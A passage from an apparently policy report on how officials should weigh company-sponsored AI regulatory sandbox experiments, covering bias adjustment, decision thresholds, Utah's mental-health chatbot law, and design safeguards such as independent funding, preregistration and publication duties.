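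This does not justify letting companies hide results. The official has to know how many tests the company ran, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the number tends to hurt the evaluator. The average of all three normal tests, with a standard deviation of about 5.8, would also be better than the corrected best one. But a company that is allowed to choose what to report has more reason to run extra tests, so a regulator that bans selection may end up with less evidence.

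### Adjusting an estimate and its margin of error

Many experiments produce an estimate rather than a yes or no. Medical statisticians have a method for these called bias-adjusted synthesis. It shifts the estimate to allow for likely bias, and widens the margin of error because the exact size of the bias is unknown.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, applied it to studies of anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. It stops them from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. (The lead author is Rebecca Turner, not the Turner of the antidepressant studies.) The method has four steps:

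1. Write down the exact question that the decision depends on.
2. For each study, describe an ideal version with no flaws in how the researchers carried it out.
3. Compare the real study with the ideal one to find flaws in its conduct, and compare the ideal one with the question to find differences in people, treatment or outcome.
4. Ask several assessors how large an effect each bias could produce by itself. Each gives a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the truth as to miss it, or a 67% range.

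One Swedish study compared treated women with untreated women, many of whom had given birth in earlier years. It put the odds of developing antibodies with the injection at 0.24 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.10. Four assessors then adjusted for biases that did not depend on how well the injection worked. The benefit looked smaller and much less certain after the adjustment, which raised the estimate to 0.39 and widened the interval to between 0.05 and 3.04.

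When eight studies were combined, however, adjusting for all the biases increased the estimated benefit by about 10%, because some of the biases had made the injection look less effective than it was. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, almost tripled, but the evidence for the injection remained strong. An official should therefore not assume that every adjustment will count against the sponsor.

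The first report's average of 400 staff hours per firm makes a simple example. Suppose the standard error is 50 hours, so the 95% interval runs from about 300 to 500. The ministry's assessors identify three biases:

| Source of bias | Best guess | 67% range |
|---|---|---|
| Firms would have done some of the work without the rule | 100 hours too high | 50 to 150 too high |
| Firms were doing the task for the first time | 60 hours too high | 20 to 100 too high |
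| The volunteers had legal departments, unlike many other firms | 40 hours too low | 120 too low to 40 too high |

The calculation is short:

1. The best guesses add up to 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 hours too high, so the adjusted estimate is 280 hours.
2. A 67% range extends about one standard deviation on each side, so the standard deviations are 50, 40 and 80. The official squares these and the original standard error, adds them up, and takes the square root. The result is √(50² + 40² + 80² + 50²), or about 114 hours.
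3. The new 95% interval is 280 plus or minus about 223, or roughly 57 to 503 hours.

If the ministry would accept a burden of up to 350 hours, the report taken at face value implies an 84% chance that the rule exceeds the limit. Adjusting for sponsorship lowers that chance to about 27%, so the rule would probably stay within the limit.

Recruiting more firms of the same kind would barely reduce the uncertainty; even with thousands of firms, the biases would leave a standard deviation of about 102 hours. The third range may also be too narrow, because a small group of volunteers can leave the result for other firms almost completely unknown, as in the example of 50 volunteers among 1,000 firms.

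The calculation assumes that the biases are independent, which is doubtful if one sponsor made all the choices. If the three errors always moved together, the combined standard deviation would be 177 hours instead of 114. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise dealing with selective reporting before making these adjustments. The official should also avoid counting one bias twice, for instance by correcting for a harsh comparator and then subtracting a general "sponsorship" penalty that already includes that bias.

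The work takes little enough time to be practical for an important rule. Turner and colleagues suggest four or five assessors, who each need about two hours per study. One person also needs at least three hours to complete the checklist. Ideally, the assessors should not know the results while they judge the biases. If their opinions differ widely, the ministry should show the result for each assessor, because an average would hide the disagreement.

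### Trying a range of assumptions

All these calculations need figures for bias, which nobody has measured in AI policy experiments. In medicine, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine expert opinion with biases measured across a large collection of earlier studies (*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*). AI policy has no such collection, so the official's figures are opinions, and a single precise answer would hide this.

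It is more honest to try several assumptions and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the probability that a claim is true after one favourable report, using the 80/20 test:

| Prior probability | One test | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 47% | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% | 72% |

An official who needs to be 95% sure needs better evidence, whatever the company says about hidden tests, because no figure in the table is that high. An official who begins at 70% and needs to be only 60% sure can decide without knowing the number of hidden tests, because every figure in that row is high enough.

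The official who begins at 50% and needs 60% has a harder case, and can work out how much selection would change the decision. If the company reported the best of four tests, the official still reaches 63%, but if it reported the best of five, the official ends up just under 60%. A company is unlikely to have run five separate four-month trials of its hiring software, each with its own group of employers. It could easily have tried five definitions of a "serious" complaint, but those would overlap and so weaken the evidence less than five separate trials.

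The official should also vary the quality of the test in the calculation. The second report relies on four months without a serious complaint, which bad software might also achieve. If safe software would achieve this 95% of the time and unsafe software 80% of the time, the ratio is only 1.19, and the probability that the software is safe rises from 50% to 54%. The increase would be this small even if the company had run a single trial and published everything, so the official would learn more by asking for a better measure than by investigating the sponsor further.

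## Which decisions the evidence can support

An official who concludes that a company's claim is 60% likely to be true still has to decide what to do about it. Those odds are a good reason to explain a clause better if the claim is that firms are misreading it, but a poor reason to exempt hiring software from the law permanently if the claim is that the software is safe.

### What each kind of claim can justify

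The table covers the five kinds of claim. It assumes that a company ran the experiment and that nobody independent checked the results.

| Claim | What the experiment could justify | What it could not justify alone |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is unclear | New guidance, definitions or examples | Dropping the requirement |
| Firms can't comply | A later deadline or another way to comply | The conclusion that most firms would fail |
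| Compliance costs too much | A search for cheaper methods | An exemption |
| The rule does little for the public | A proper study of its effects | Repeal |
| The product is safe | A further supervised trial | Use without supervision |

Company-sponsored experiments are most useful for finding unclear wording. If several firms misread a clause, the ministry can rewrite it, and if a firm was only pretending to be confused, the ministry loses a little drafting time. Firms are also likely to notice when two laws conflict, because one product may fall under several laws at once. The CybeRights Center policy note describes a national pilot that combined telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities. The pilot did more good by revealing where their rules overlapped or conflicted than by clearing individual products.

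When a firm fails to comply, the ministry should first look for another way to reach the same goal. Some participants at the CybeRights workshop said synthetic test data had not always been good enough for real experiments. If hiring firms had that problem, the ministry could give them supervised access to real applications and still require them to test.

Claims about cost are weak without records. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank on data policy, argues that sandboxes reduce participants' compliance costs. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025) bases this on feedback that Britain's data protection regulator collected from firms in its own sandbox. Those firms estimated savings of up to £500,000. The highest estimate depends on what a firm thinks it would otherwise have paid lawyers and consultants. Invoices and timesheets from similar projects would be much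 better evidence.

Regulators need independent measurements of public benefit and safety, because the people harmed are usually outside the company. Upstart's own tests did not show the gap between Black and white applicants, and Doctronic's own physicians judged its renewals. Results like these can justify another stage of testing, measured by someone outside the company.

One contributor to the CybeRights note objects to calling anything that comes out of a sandbox "evidence", arguing that the word implies verifiable and reproducible proof, which a sandbox with no research design can't produce. The contributor prefers "outcomes", which different audiences can use differently. Engineers might want technical benchmarks, while investors might want to know which projects failed.

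Without a comparison, a company-sponsored policy experiment cannot show whether a rule caused any public benefit. It can still reveal clauses that contradict each other, since those contradictions exist whether or not anyone wrote down a hypothesis first. Calling it something other than an experiment would not stop a minister from citing a weak result, so officials still have to ask what each result is evidence of.

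### How sure the official needs to be

The standard of proof should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a claim that turns out to be true, and *L* the loss from acting on one that turns out to be false. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. That is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

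Suppose that waiving the draft rule would save firms £1 million a year if hiring software is safe without it, but would do £4 million of net harm a year, mostly to applicants, if it is not. The table covers five years of effects and includes a guidance note for comparison.

| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance note on a confusing clause | £0.2 million | £0.05 million | 20% |
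| Waiver that the ministry is certain to end after six months if it does harm | £5 million | £2 million | 29% |
| The same waiver, with an even chance that it continues despite the harm | £5 million | £11 million | 69% |
| Permanent exemption | £5 million | £20 million | 80% |

Granting the reviewable waiver requires much less confidence than granting the exemption, because a waiver that proves mistaken can end after six months and one that succeeds can continue. But the time limit helps only if someone counts wrongful rejections during those months and the ministry acts on the results.

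After the second report, the probability that the software is safe rose from 50% to 54%. No figure in the last column is between those two numbers, so the official should make the same decision with or without the report.

Adding up the savings and harm in pounds also leaves out fairness, since firms would receive the savings and applicants would suffer most of the harm. If the ministry gave the harm double weight, it would need 89% confidence to justify the exemption and 44% to justify the reviewable waiver.

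The Utah Office of AI Policy follows a similar principle without the arithmetic. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm and when the harm would be harder to undo. An agreement changes how a rule applies to one company for up to 12 months. The office can extend the agreement twice, or end it at any time for any reason. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule itself.

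A temporary waiver may be hard to end. Provincial regulators in Canada let cryptocurrency trading platforms operate under temporary exemptions from securities law. Allen, drawing on research by the law professor Doug Sarro, reports that the platforms still could not comply when the exemptions ran out. The regulators made the exemptions permanent rather than enforce the law, which would in effect have closed the businesses. By the time a waiver expires, a business has staff and customers who would suffer if it closed, so an official should decide how the waiver will end before granting it.

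Nabil (2025), in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, supports sandboxes but criticises the proposed American SANDBOX Act because its waivers could last up to twelve years with renewals. Nabil would limit tests to one or two years, waive a rule only if it seriously obstructs the test, and use what regulators learn to reform the rules for all similar firms. Otherwise, a few well-connected companies could keep an advantage over their competitors for a decade.

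### Simplifying a rule or relaxing it

A ministry that learns its rule is causing trouble can simplify the rule or relax it. Simplification, as the CybeRights note uses the term, makes a rule easier to follow through greater clarity, consistency and better guidance. Relaxation lowers the standard itself.

Its contributors argue that evidence that a rule is difficult, costly or inconvenient to follow does not by itself justify relaxing it. They think such evidence more often means that firms need clearer guidance or shared infrastructure, or that authorities need to coordinate better. They take the same view of claims about efficiency and competitiveness. Where innovation and people's rights do conflict, the contributors suggest that the relevant authorities decide together, and involve the EU's AI Office and other member states where appropriate.

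An official can usually tell simplification from relaxation by asking whether the change permits anything that the old rule forbade. A standard form for reporting test results is simplification, because firms still have to run the tests. An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 staff is relaxation, even if the ministry describes it as cutting red tape.

Some changes are harder to classify. When the EU changed "free of errors" to "to the best extent possible" in its data rules, it lowered the written standard, but nobody could have met the old one. The Digital Omnibus on AI began as a simplification proposal, but postponing the high-risk rules also relaxed them for as long as the delay lasts.

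Two of the note's recommendations conflict. It recommends using evidence of difficulty to find where guidance should be clearer, but also agreeing in advance that nobody will use failed cases to justify relaxation or simplification, which by the note's own definition includes clearer guidance. A ban on citing failures would also protect requirements that no firm can meet. Investigating why each test failed would be better, since a firm that made no effort can produce the same result as one that faced an impossible demand.

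### When cost is a good reason to change a rule

The contributors say only that a rule's cost is not enough by itself to justify changing it. Their position still allows changing a rule that costs a great deal and protects hardly anyone.

Suppose the new documentation takes each of 1,000 firms 280 hours a year, the first report's adjusted estimate. At £40 an hour, the rule costs £11.2 million a year. If it prevents 10,000 wrongful rejections a year, preventing each one costs £1,120, and the ministry has a good case for keeping the rule. If it prevents only 50, preventing each one costs £224,000. The first report measured hours but not rejections, so the official can't use it to judge which number of rejections is closer to the truth.

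Even if the number is 50, the ministry should look for a cheaper rule before it gives up on protection. If spot checks cost £1.1 million a year and prevented 45 of the 50 rejections, the documentation would cost £10.1 million more to prevent the other five, or about £2 million each. That would be a sound argument for relaxing the rule, and it depends on the cost figures.

A government may have decided that some protections, such as the ban on racial discrimination, should not depend on a calculation like this. It can still look for a cheaper way to enforce them.

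The contributors place the burden of proof on whoever wants a lower standard. This is a sensible default when a mistake would harm people who had no say, but it can make a rule that has never prevented any harm as hard to remove as one that works. If the ministry has the power to collect data on rejections, it should do so itself rather than wait for companies to prove that the rule is useless.

An old rule may also block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent, as Utah's AI office notes. To show this, a company has to explain what the rule was for and why its product does not pose that danger. Officials can check much of that argument without trusting the company's figures.

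### Whether regulators need sandboxes to learn

Supporters of sandboxes argue that regulators can't understand new AI systems without working closely with the firms that build them. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe made this case in a 2023 blog post, which Allen quotes at length before arguing against it. Ringe wrote that legislation is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and two years later Ringe thought it was already partly outdated. A sandbox can adapt faster, give firms legal certainty, and reveal dangers in a controlled setting before a product reaches everyone.

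The OECD counted about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide in 2023. It called for firms to cooperate with several kinds of authority, including competition and data protection authorities, and stressed that regulators need technical expertise to run AI sandboxes.

CIPL likewise argues that regulators learn from hands-on experience and direct contact with innovators. It recommends that regulators enforce rules leniently, where appropriate, for participants acting in good faith. CIPL belongs to the law firm Hunton, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies and clients of its advisory projects. Some of those companies could benefit from more lenient enforcement. Most of the organisations CIPL thanks for comments are public authorities, several of which run sandboxes and have their own reasons to favour them.

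Allen replies that a sandbox changes a regulator's incentives. Once an agency has chosen a firm and spent months helping it, the agency shares responsibility for the firm's success and may become its "cheerleader". It may then hesitate to share bad news with other regulators. Allen also describes cognitive capture, in which officials who get most of their information from companies can adopt the companies' outlook without noticing, especially if they don't understand the technology well enough to argue. This problem is in addition to the unrepresentative mix of firms that apply.

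Allen argues that regulators can learn without sandboxes, citing a 2019 report by a United Nations working group on financial technology and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The report found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Allen accepts that rules must sometimes change, but prefers changes that apply to a whole industry, such as lighter licensing for low-risk firms.

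The two sides are closer on learning than they first appear. CIPL says that advice services, reviews or round tables may work as well as a sandbox, and cost less, if a regulator mainly wants to understand a technology and does not need a live experiment. This concession is believable because CIPL promotes sandboxes.

There is still disagreement about when a regulator needs a live test. Talking with a company can reveal that a clause is ambiguous, but not how a product behaves with real people. No meeting with Doctronic would have revealed that its AI would complete only about a quarter of requests. The 2019 report also dealt with financial products, and AI systems may be harder to predict from a description.

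Allen's warning about capture is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Canadian exemptions fit the theory, although the regulators may also have been thinking of customers who would have lost their trading platforms. Informal contact carries some of the same risk, since an official who learns about hiring software only from friendly meetings with its makers can adopt their outlook. In either case, the official should also hear from independent researchers and job applicants.

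### Utah's law on mental-health chatbots

Utah's first project on AI led to a law that added protections, although critics might expect a regulator that works closely with AI companies to end up with weaker rules.

Utah's Office of AI Policy opened in July 2024 and chose mental-health chatbots as its first subject. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that month that the office's first applicant for regulatory relief was ElizaChat, a local start-up with a chatbot that schools could offer to teenagers. Officials wanted to know which of a chatbot's activities should require a licence and how to protect the intimate information people might share with it. The office's *August Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) outlined a 60-day policy process, with findings due in October.

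The office presented its proposals to legislators on 16 October. The state announced its agreement with ElizaChat on 2 December, in a press release carried by TechBuzz News. The governor signed HB 452 in March 2025, and the law took effect on 7 May.

The table compares the proposals in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024) with the final text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025).

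| Proposal, October 2024 | Law, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ban the sale of transcripts and client data | Bans selling or sharing users' messages and health information, with some exceptions |
| Restrict advertising | Requires labels on advertisements in conversations and stops companies using messages to choose which products to advertise |
| Tell users what the app can and can't do | Requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI; an explanation of its limits is a condition of a legal defence |
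| Put users' wellbeing before engagement | A condition of the defence |
| Protect careful companies from unlicensed-practice laws and some negligence claims | Creates a defence only for claims under two provisions of the professional licensing law |
| Require human oversight until safety is established, and an outside audit, for that protection | Requires therapists' involvement, testing and regular reviews for the defence; the reviews may be internal |

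A company that breaks HB 452's rules on data, advertising or disclosure can be fined up to $2,500 for each violation. The law also offers an optional defence, which requires a company to file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. Two other conditions of the defence are that therapists are involved in developing the chatbot and that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. A company that ignores these conditions loses the defence but does not break the law, although a 2025 KUER article on the AI office's first year reported them as things a chatbot must do.

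The law therefore added firm protections for users and some protection for companies. In the same session, legislators also loosened Utah's requirement that licensed professions disclose their use of generative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, a separate bill limited this duty to cases where someone asks or the interaction is high-risk.

The sandbox test itself probably contributed little to HB 452. The main protections were already in the October proposals, before the state had announced any agreement with ElizaChat. The Future of Privacy Forum credits both the agreement and the Utah Office of AI Policy's talks with stakeholders with helping to shape the law. The office's own account, *Policy Work*, credits "research and stakeholder engagement". ElizaChat could still have influenced the proposals as an applicant, for instance by showing officials where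 the licensing rules were unclear. Under the agreement, ElizaChat had to share data and follow a safety plan, and in return it got 30 days to fix any problem if its chatbot strayed into a therapist's work. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* that the office had learned from that data, but the interview took place after the law passed.

Most of the known evidence came from ordinary research. The Utah Office of AI Policy said it had spoken with hundreds of people, including clinicians, insurers and academics, and had held a public session. It also reviewed scientific studies, which found some AI tools safe and effective and others not. In a survey, about 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). That figure is a reason to take the problem seriously,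 but it counts therapists, not clients, so it does not show how often chatbots cause harm.

This supports Allen's view that regulators can learn a lot without waiving any rules. It also counts against the idea that learning about an industry always leads to deregulation, though one state's law can't show whether it usually does.

The evidence was adequate for some parts of the law and thin for others. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine imposes little burden, and the legislature can easily repeal the requirement, so modest evidence was enough. The legal defence depends on a claim that is much harder to prove, that a chatbot is no riskier than a licensed therapist, and the company tests that claim itself. ElizaChat's trial in schools could help, since the company must report to the state on safety and outcomes. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes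 the trial and its safeguards without giving any results.

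## How to design an experiment that can be trusted

Preventing bias in an experiment is easier than estimating it afterwards. A ministry that commissions a trial, or sets the terms on which a company may run one, can decide who controls the money, what goes in the plan, which firms take part, who sees the raw data and when the results are published. It should settle all of this before the trial starts, because a sponsor that has already seen a bad result has much more reason to object.

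### Funding and control

A sponsor that pays researchers directly can choose people who are likely to agree with it and stop hiring those who don't. To prevent this, the sponsor can fund a separate body that chooses and pays the researchers. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American organisation founded in 1980, does this for research on air pollution from vehicles. In 2000, it typically received half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, according to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000).

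The EPA and 19 vehicle and engine companies still sponsor the Health Effects Institute's research programme, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). HigherGov, a database of American government awards, records a $15 million EPA grant to HEI for the five years to August 2030.

HEI, not the companies, chooses the researchers. It invites proposals, outside scientists assess them, and a research committee selects the studies, subject to the board's approval. A separate committee then reviews each finished study and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

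HEI's best-known project arose from a dispute over two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The other study, which used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA relied on both to support new limits on fine particles. Industry and members of Congress questioned the results, and some critics demanded the data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential.

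Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. An expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which worked in two stages:

1. It audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It got 28% instead of 26% for the six cities, and 18% instead of 17% for the larger study.
2. It tried other statistical methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or for another pollutant, sulphur dioxide.

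Vehicle makers had therefore helped pay for work that strengthened the case for limits on pollution from vehicles. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has also corrected research it paid for. It published *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) after scientists found a problem with a statistical method used in a large HEI-funded study. Two episodes can't show how often this structure protects research from pressure, but in both a sponsor might have preferred that HEI say nothing.

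This kind of independence takes time. Krewski's team worked from 1998 to 2000, after the EPA had already set its limits. HEI also consults its sponsors about its five-year research plan, so a company could steer it away from an awkward question without interfering in any study. A government funder may not be neutral either. HigherGov's record lists the EPA's grant under three official goals, including protecting American car jobs. In the official's case, the ministry wrote the draft rule on hiring software and may want it to succeed, so neither the ministry nor the companies should choose the researchers. A ministry could copy HEI by collecting several years' contributions in advance, so that no company can stop paying after one bad result.

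Meta kept more control over its studies of the 2020 US election, in which outside academics and Meta's researchers tested how changes to Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credits them with "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

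Michael Wagner, the journalism professor appointed to observe the project, was less satisfied. After spending more than 500 hours in meetings and interviewing 41 people, he considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta paid for the research and could block work on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also refused to let the academics invent new features to test, so they could find out whether existing options, such as a feed with the newest posts first, changed people's attitudes, but not whether a better design would.

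Somebody has to protect users' privacy, and it can be someone independent of the sponsor. In a trial of hiring software, the data protection authority could decide whether a request for data was too intrusive.

A sponsor with strong views can still pay for a study that disappoints it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tested regular cash payments, which Altman had promoted for years. It used a lottery to decide which 1,000 people on low incomes would get $1,000 a month for three years and which 2,000 others would get $50 a month. University economists worked on the analysis with OpenResearch's staff and registered their plans in advance.

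The results were mixed. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received the larger payment worked over an hour less per week than those who received the smaller one, and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. A companion study found that stress and access to food improved at first, but the gains faded. Opponents of basic income could quote much of this, so it is hard to argue that Altman's money decided the outcome. His interest was also less direct than that of a company seeking a waiver for its own product.

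### A plan written in advance

A preregistered plan prevents selective reporting only if it names one main measure, the number of firms, the statistical test, how to handle firms that drop out, and which result would count as a failure. One contributor to the CybeRights Center note on EU sandboxes wants legislators to set such a protocol before any sandbox experiment starts.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large heart research trials of drugs and dietary supplements, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two (8%) found one.

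Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they could have presented many of those trials as successes, and the success rate might have stayed close to the old one.

The drop from 57% to 8% is too large to be chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. Kaplan and Irvin compared trials before and after a cutoff date, and other things changed over the same period. Ordinary heart treatment got better, so a new drug had less to add, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out placebo use, which had not changed, and company funding, because trials that companies helped to fund were no more likely to succeed. To isolate the effect of registration, they would have needed similar unregistered trials from the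 same years, and there were none.

Writing a plan takes a few days, which is less work than any other safeguard. Researchers can still adapt the experiment, as long as they date and explain each change. But a sponsor can easily get around the plan by registering a vague measure such as "compliance burden", by listing twenty measures and highlighting the one with the best result, or by running a private trial first and registering only a repeat of what worked. The official should therefore ask for one precisely defined main measure and a signed list of earlier tests, and have someone compare the final report with the plan.

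Even a good plan can't cover changes that the sponsor makes without telling anyone. One of Meta's election experiments compared a newest-first Facebook feed with the ordinary, algorithm-ranked feed. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate set of Meta data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

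A rough calculation shows how much this could matter:

1. Suppose the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts. The ordinary feed then contained about 59.
2. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts from the ordinary feed, it would have contained about 78 without them (59 divided by 0.76).
3. The ordinary feed would then have had 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% fewer.

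The size of the correction is uncertain. The calculation may exaggerate it, because the drop began about 40 days into a 90-day experiment and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently. But a surge of falsehoods after the election could have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect.

The same changes affect a newer paper from the project. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from some users' feeds had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Meta had already cleaned up everyone's feed by then, and the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experiment is good evidence about the effect of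 removing a few more posts, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if Meta stopped cleaning up feeds altogether.

A company that tests hiring software should have to log every change to the product during the trial and report it within a day or so. If an update arrives in the second month, the evaluators can analyse the periods before and after it separately.

### Which firms take part, and what they are compared with

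Random selection and random assignment can each improve a trial. Random selection means drawing participants by lot from everyone the rule would affect, so that the results apply to all of them. Random assignment means deciding by lot which participants get which version of the rule, so that the groups differ only by chance. Meta's election experiments used random assignment among people who had agreed to take part. The comparison between the groups was fair, but such volunteers may not resemble other users.

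To select firms at random, the ministry needs a list of those the rule would cover. It can build one from business registers, software directories and the employers that buy the products. If 50 of 1,000 affected firms are large, a simple lottery for 150 places would pick only seven or eight large firms, too few to learn much about them. The ministry could draw 30 large firms instead, and give each less weight than a smaller firm in the overall average.

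A cheaper method is to set quotas, where the organisers decide how many small, medium and large firms they want and accept volunteers until each group is full. This controls the mix of sizes, but the keenest firms still fill the places. In the energy-letter trials, adjusting for known differences between sites did not correct the predictions, so a size quota would probably leave much of the bias in an AI trial too.

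Firms may complain if they lose the lottery for a pleasant task, or refuse the task if they win. A sponsor can fill the places of firms that refuse with friendly ones, so the organisers should draw a numbered reserve list at the start and work down it in order. They should also ask who did the work at each firm, because a company can make a hard rule look easy by hiring a specialist for the trial.

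The comparison needs as much protection from bias as the selection does, because a sponsor who writes both versions of a rule can make one of them clumsy. A simple remedy is to let supporters of each version write it, and to give both versions the same length and amount of guidance. Firms assigned to different versions should not attend the same workshop until they have finished, because they may borrow from each other.

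### Raw records and independent reanalysis

When outsiders can examine the original records, a sponsor has less freedom to classify events in its own favour or to report only the analysis that gave the result it wanted. Krewski's reanalysis shows that outsiders can do this even with confidential medical data. His team gave critics a real check by examining individual records under an agreement that kept participants' health histories private.

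In Meta's project, the academics had to choose between independence and access. They could have worked with the raw data as temporary Meta employees, but they refused to avoid a financial tie to the company. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

They also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. Wagner told Hendrix that one team asked for data on who followed whom, which Meta would not provide for individual users. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have provided some network data and that another team was using it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. An official can reduce this risk by asking for a complete list of the data the product collects, not just for particular files.

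A vendor's contract can prohibit customers from testing its product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI system under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Employers that buy hiring software may have signed similar terms without noticing, which would prevent them from helping an evaluator. The ministry should require vendors to waive any such clause as a condition of the trial.

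Full reanalysis is expensive, and Ho and colleagues name lack of resources and independence as central obstacles to evaluating AI properly. A random audit costs much less. If a company has misclassified 5% of its records, a check of 60 records chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The ministry can then decide whether to pay for more checking.

Companies may also bring their own earlier test results into a sandbox, and Buscemi and colleagues suggest that regulators could base guidance on them. This saves everyone time, but if the results are to support a waiver, an independent expert should be able to rerun the tests on cases the company has not seen.

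Other safeguards don't help if the company never recorded the important events. For example, evaluators can't find wrongful rejections in a log that lists only accepted applicants. Before the trial, the evaluators should list the fields they need. They should then inspect a sample of the records in the first week, while the company can still fix any gaps.

### A duty to publish

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* recommends making consent to publication a condition of entry to EU sandboxes and requiring a standard template for exit reports. The proposal covers only "key findings", so a firm and an authority could still leave out a failure by deciding it was not key. For a trial meant to change the law, the duty to publish should cover every firm that started and every measure in the trial plan.

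Companies can comply with such a duty and still influence what the public hears first. The first four of the 17 papers planned for Meta's project included the experiments that Meta's researchers had expected to show the smallest effects, and Meta had recommended doing those papers early. Headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner noted that there was an innocent explanation for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, and the academics had agreed to it. If the trial is small enough, publishing every main result on the same day avoids the problem.

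A sponsor can also interpret accurate findings in its own favor. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, before the first papers appeared, but it waited after the academics objected. But when the statement came out, the journal *Science* and Wagner both disagreed with its interpretation. An agreement can require the sponsor to publish its comments after the evaluators publish their summary, and to link to that summary.

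Contributors to the CybeRights Center note value reports published halfway through a sandbox, but warn that partial findings can be sensitive and take a lot of effort to manage. A short notice of how many firms have started, left and finished would avoid most of these problems and still make it hard to hide that a firm had dropped out.

The reporting duty also needs a penalty that works without a long legal fight, because the American law on reporting drug trials left billions of dollars in fines uncollected. A company's temporary waiver could end automatically when a report is late. In a trial without a waiver, the organisers could hold back part of each firm's payment until it hands over its data.

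### Two versions of an impact-assessment rule

Suppose the ministry is considering a new rule that would make firms assess the risks of hiring software before selling it. Facebook's 2020 experiment with impact assessments had no rival rule to compare, so this one should have two:

- **Procedure.** Each firm works through a series of steps, and decides for itself which risks matter and what to do about them.
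- **Checklist.** Each firm must test for a fixed list of harms, such as rejecting people who have taken career breaks, and report every result.

All the firms assess the same fictional product, for which they receive documents, test data and a working demonstration. An independent panel has planted ten serious faults in the product, and the main measure is how many of them a firm finds. The panel must not see either version of the rule while choosing the faults, and the people who write the rules must not see the faults. Otherwise, firms using the checklist could find more faults simply because somebody had copied its items into the test.

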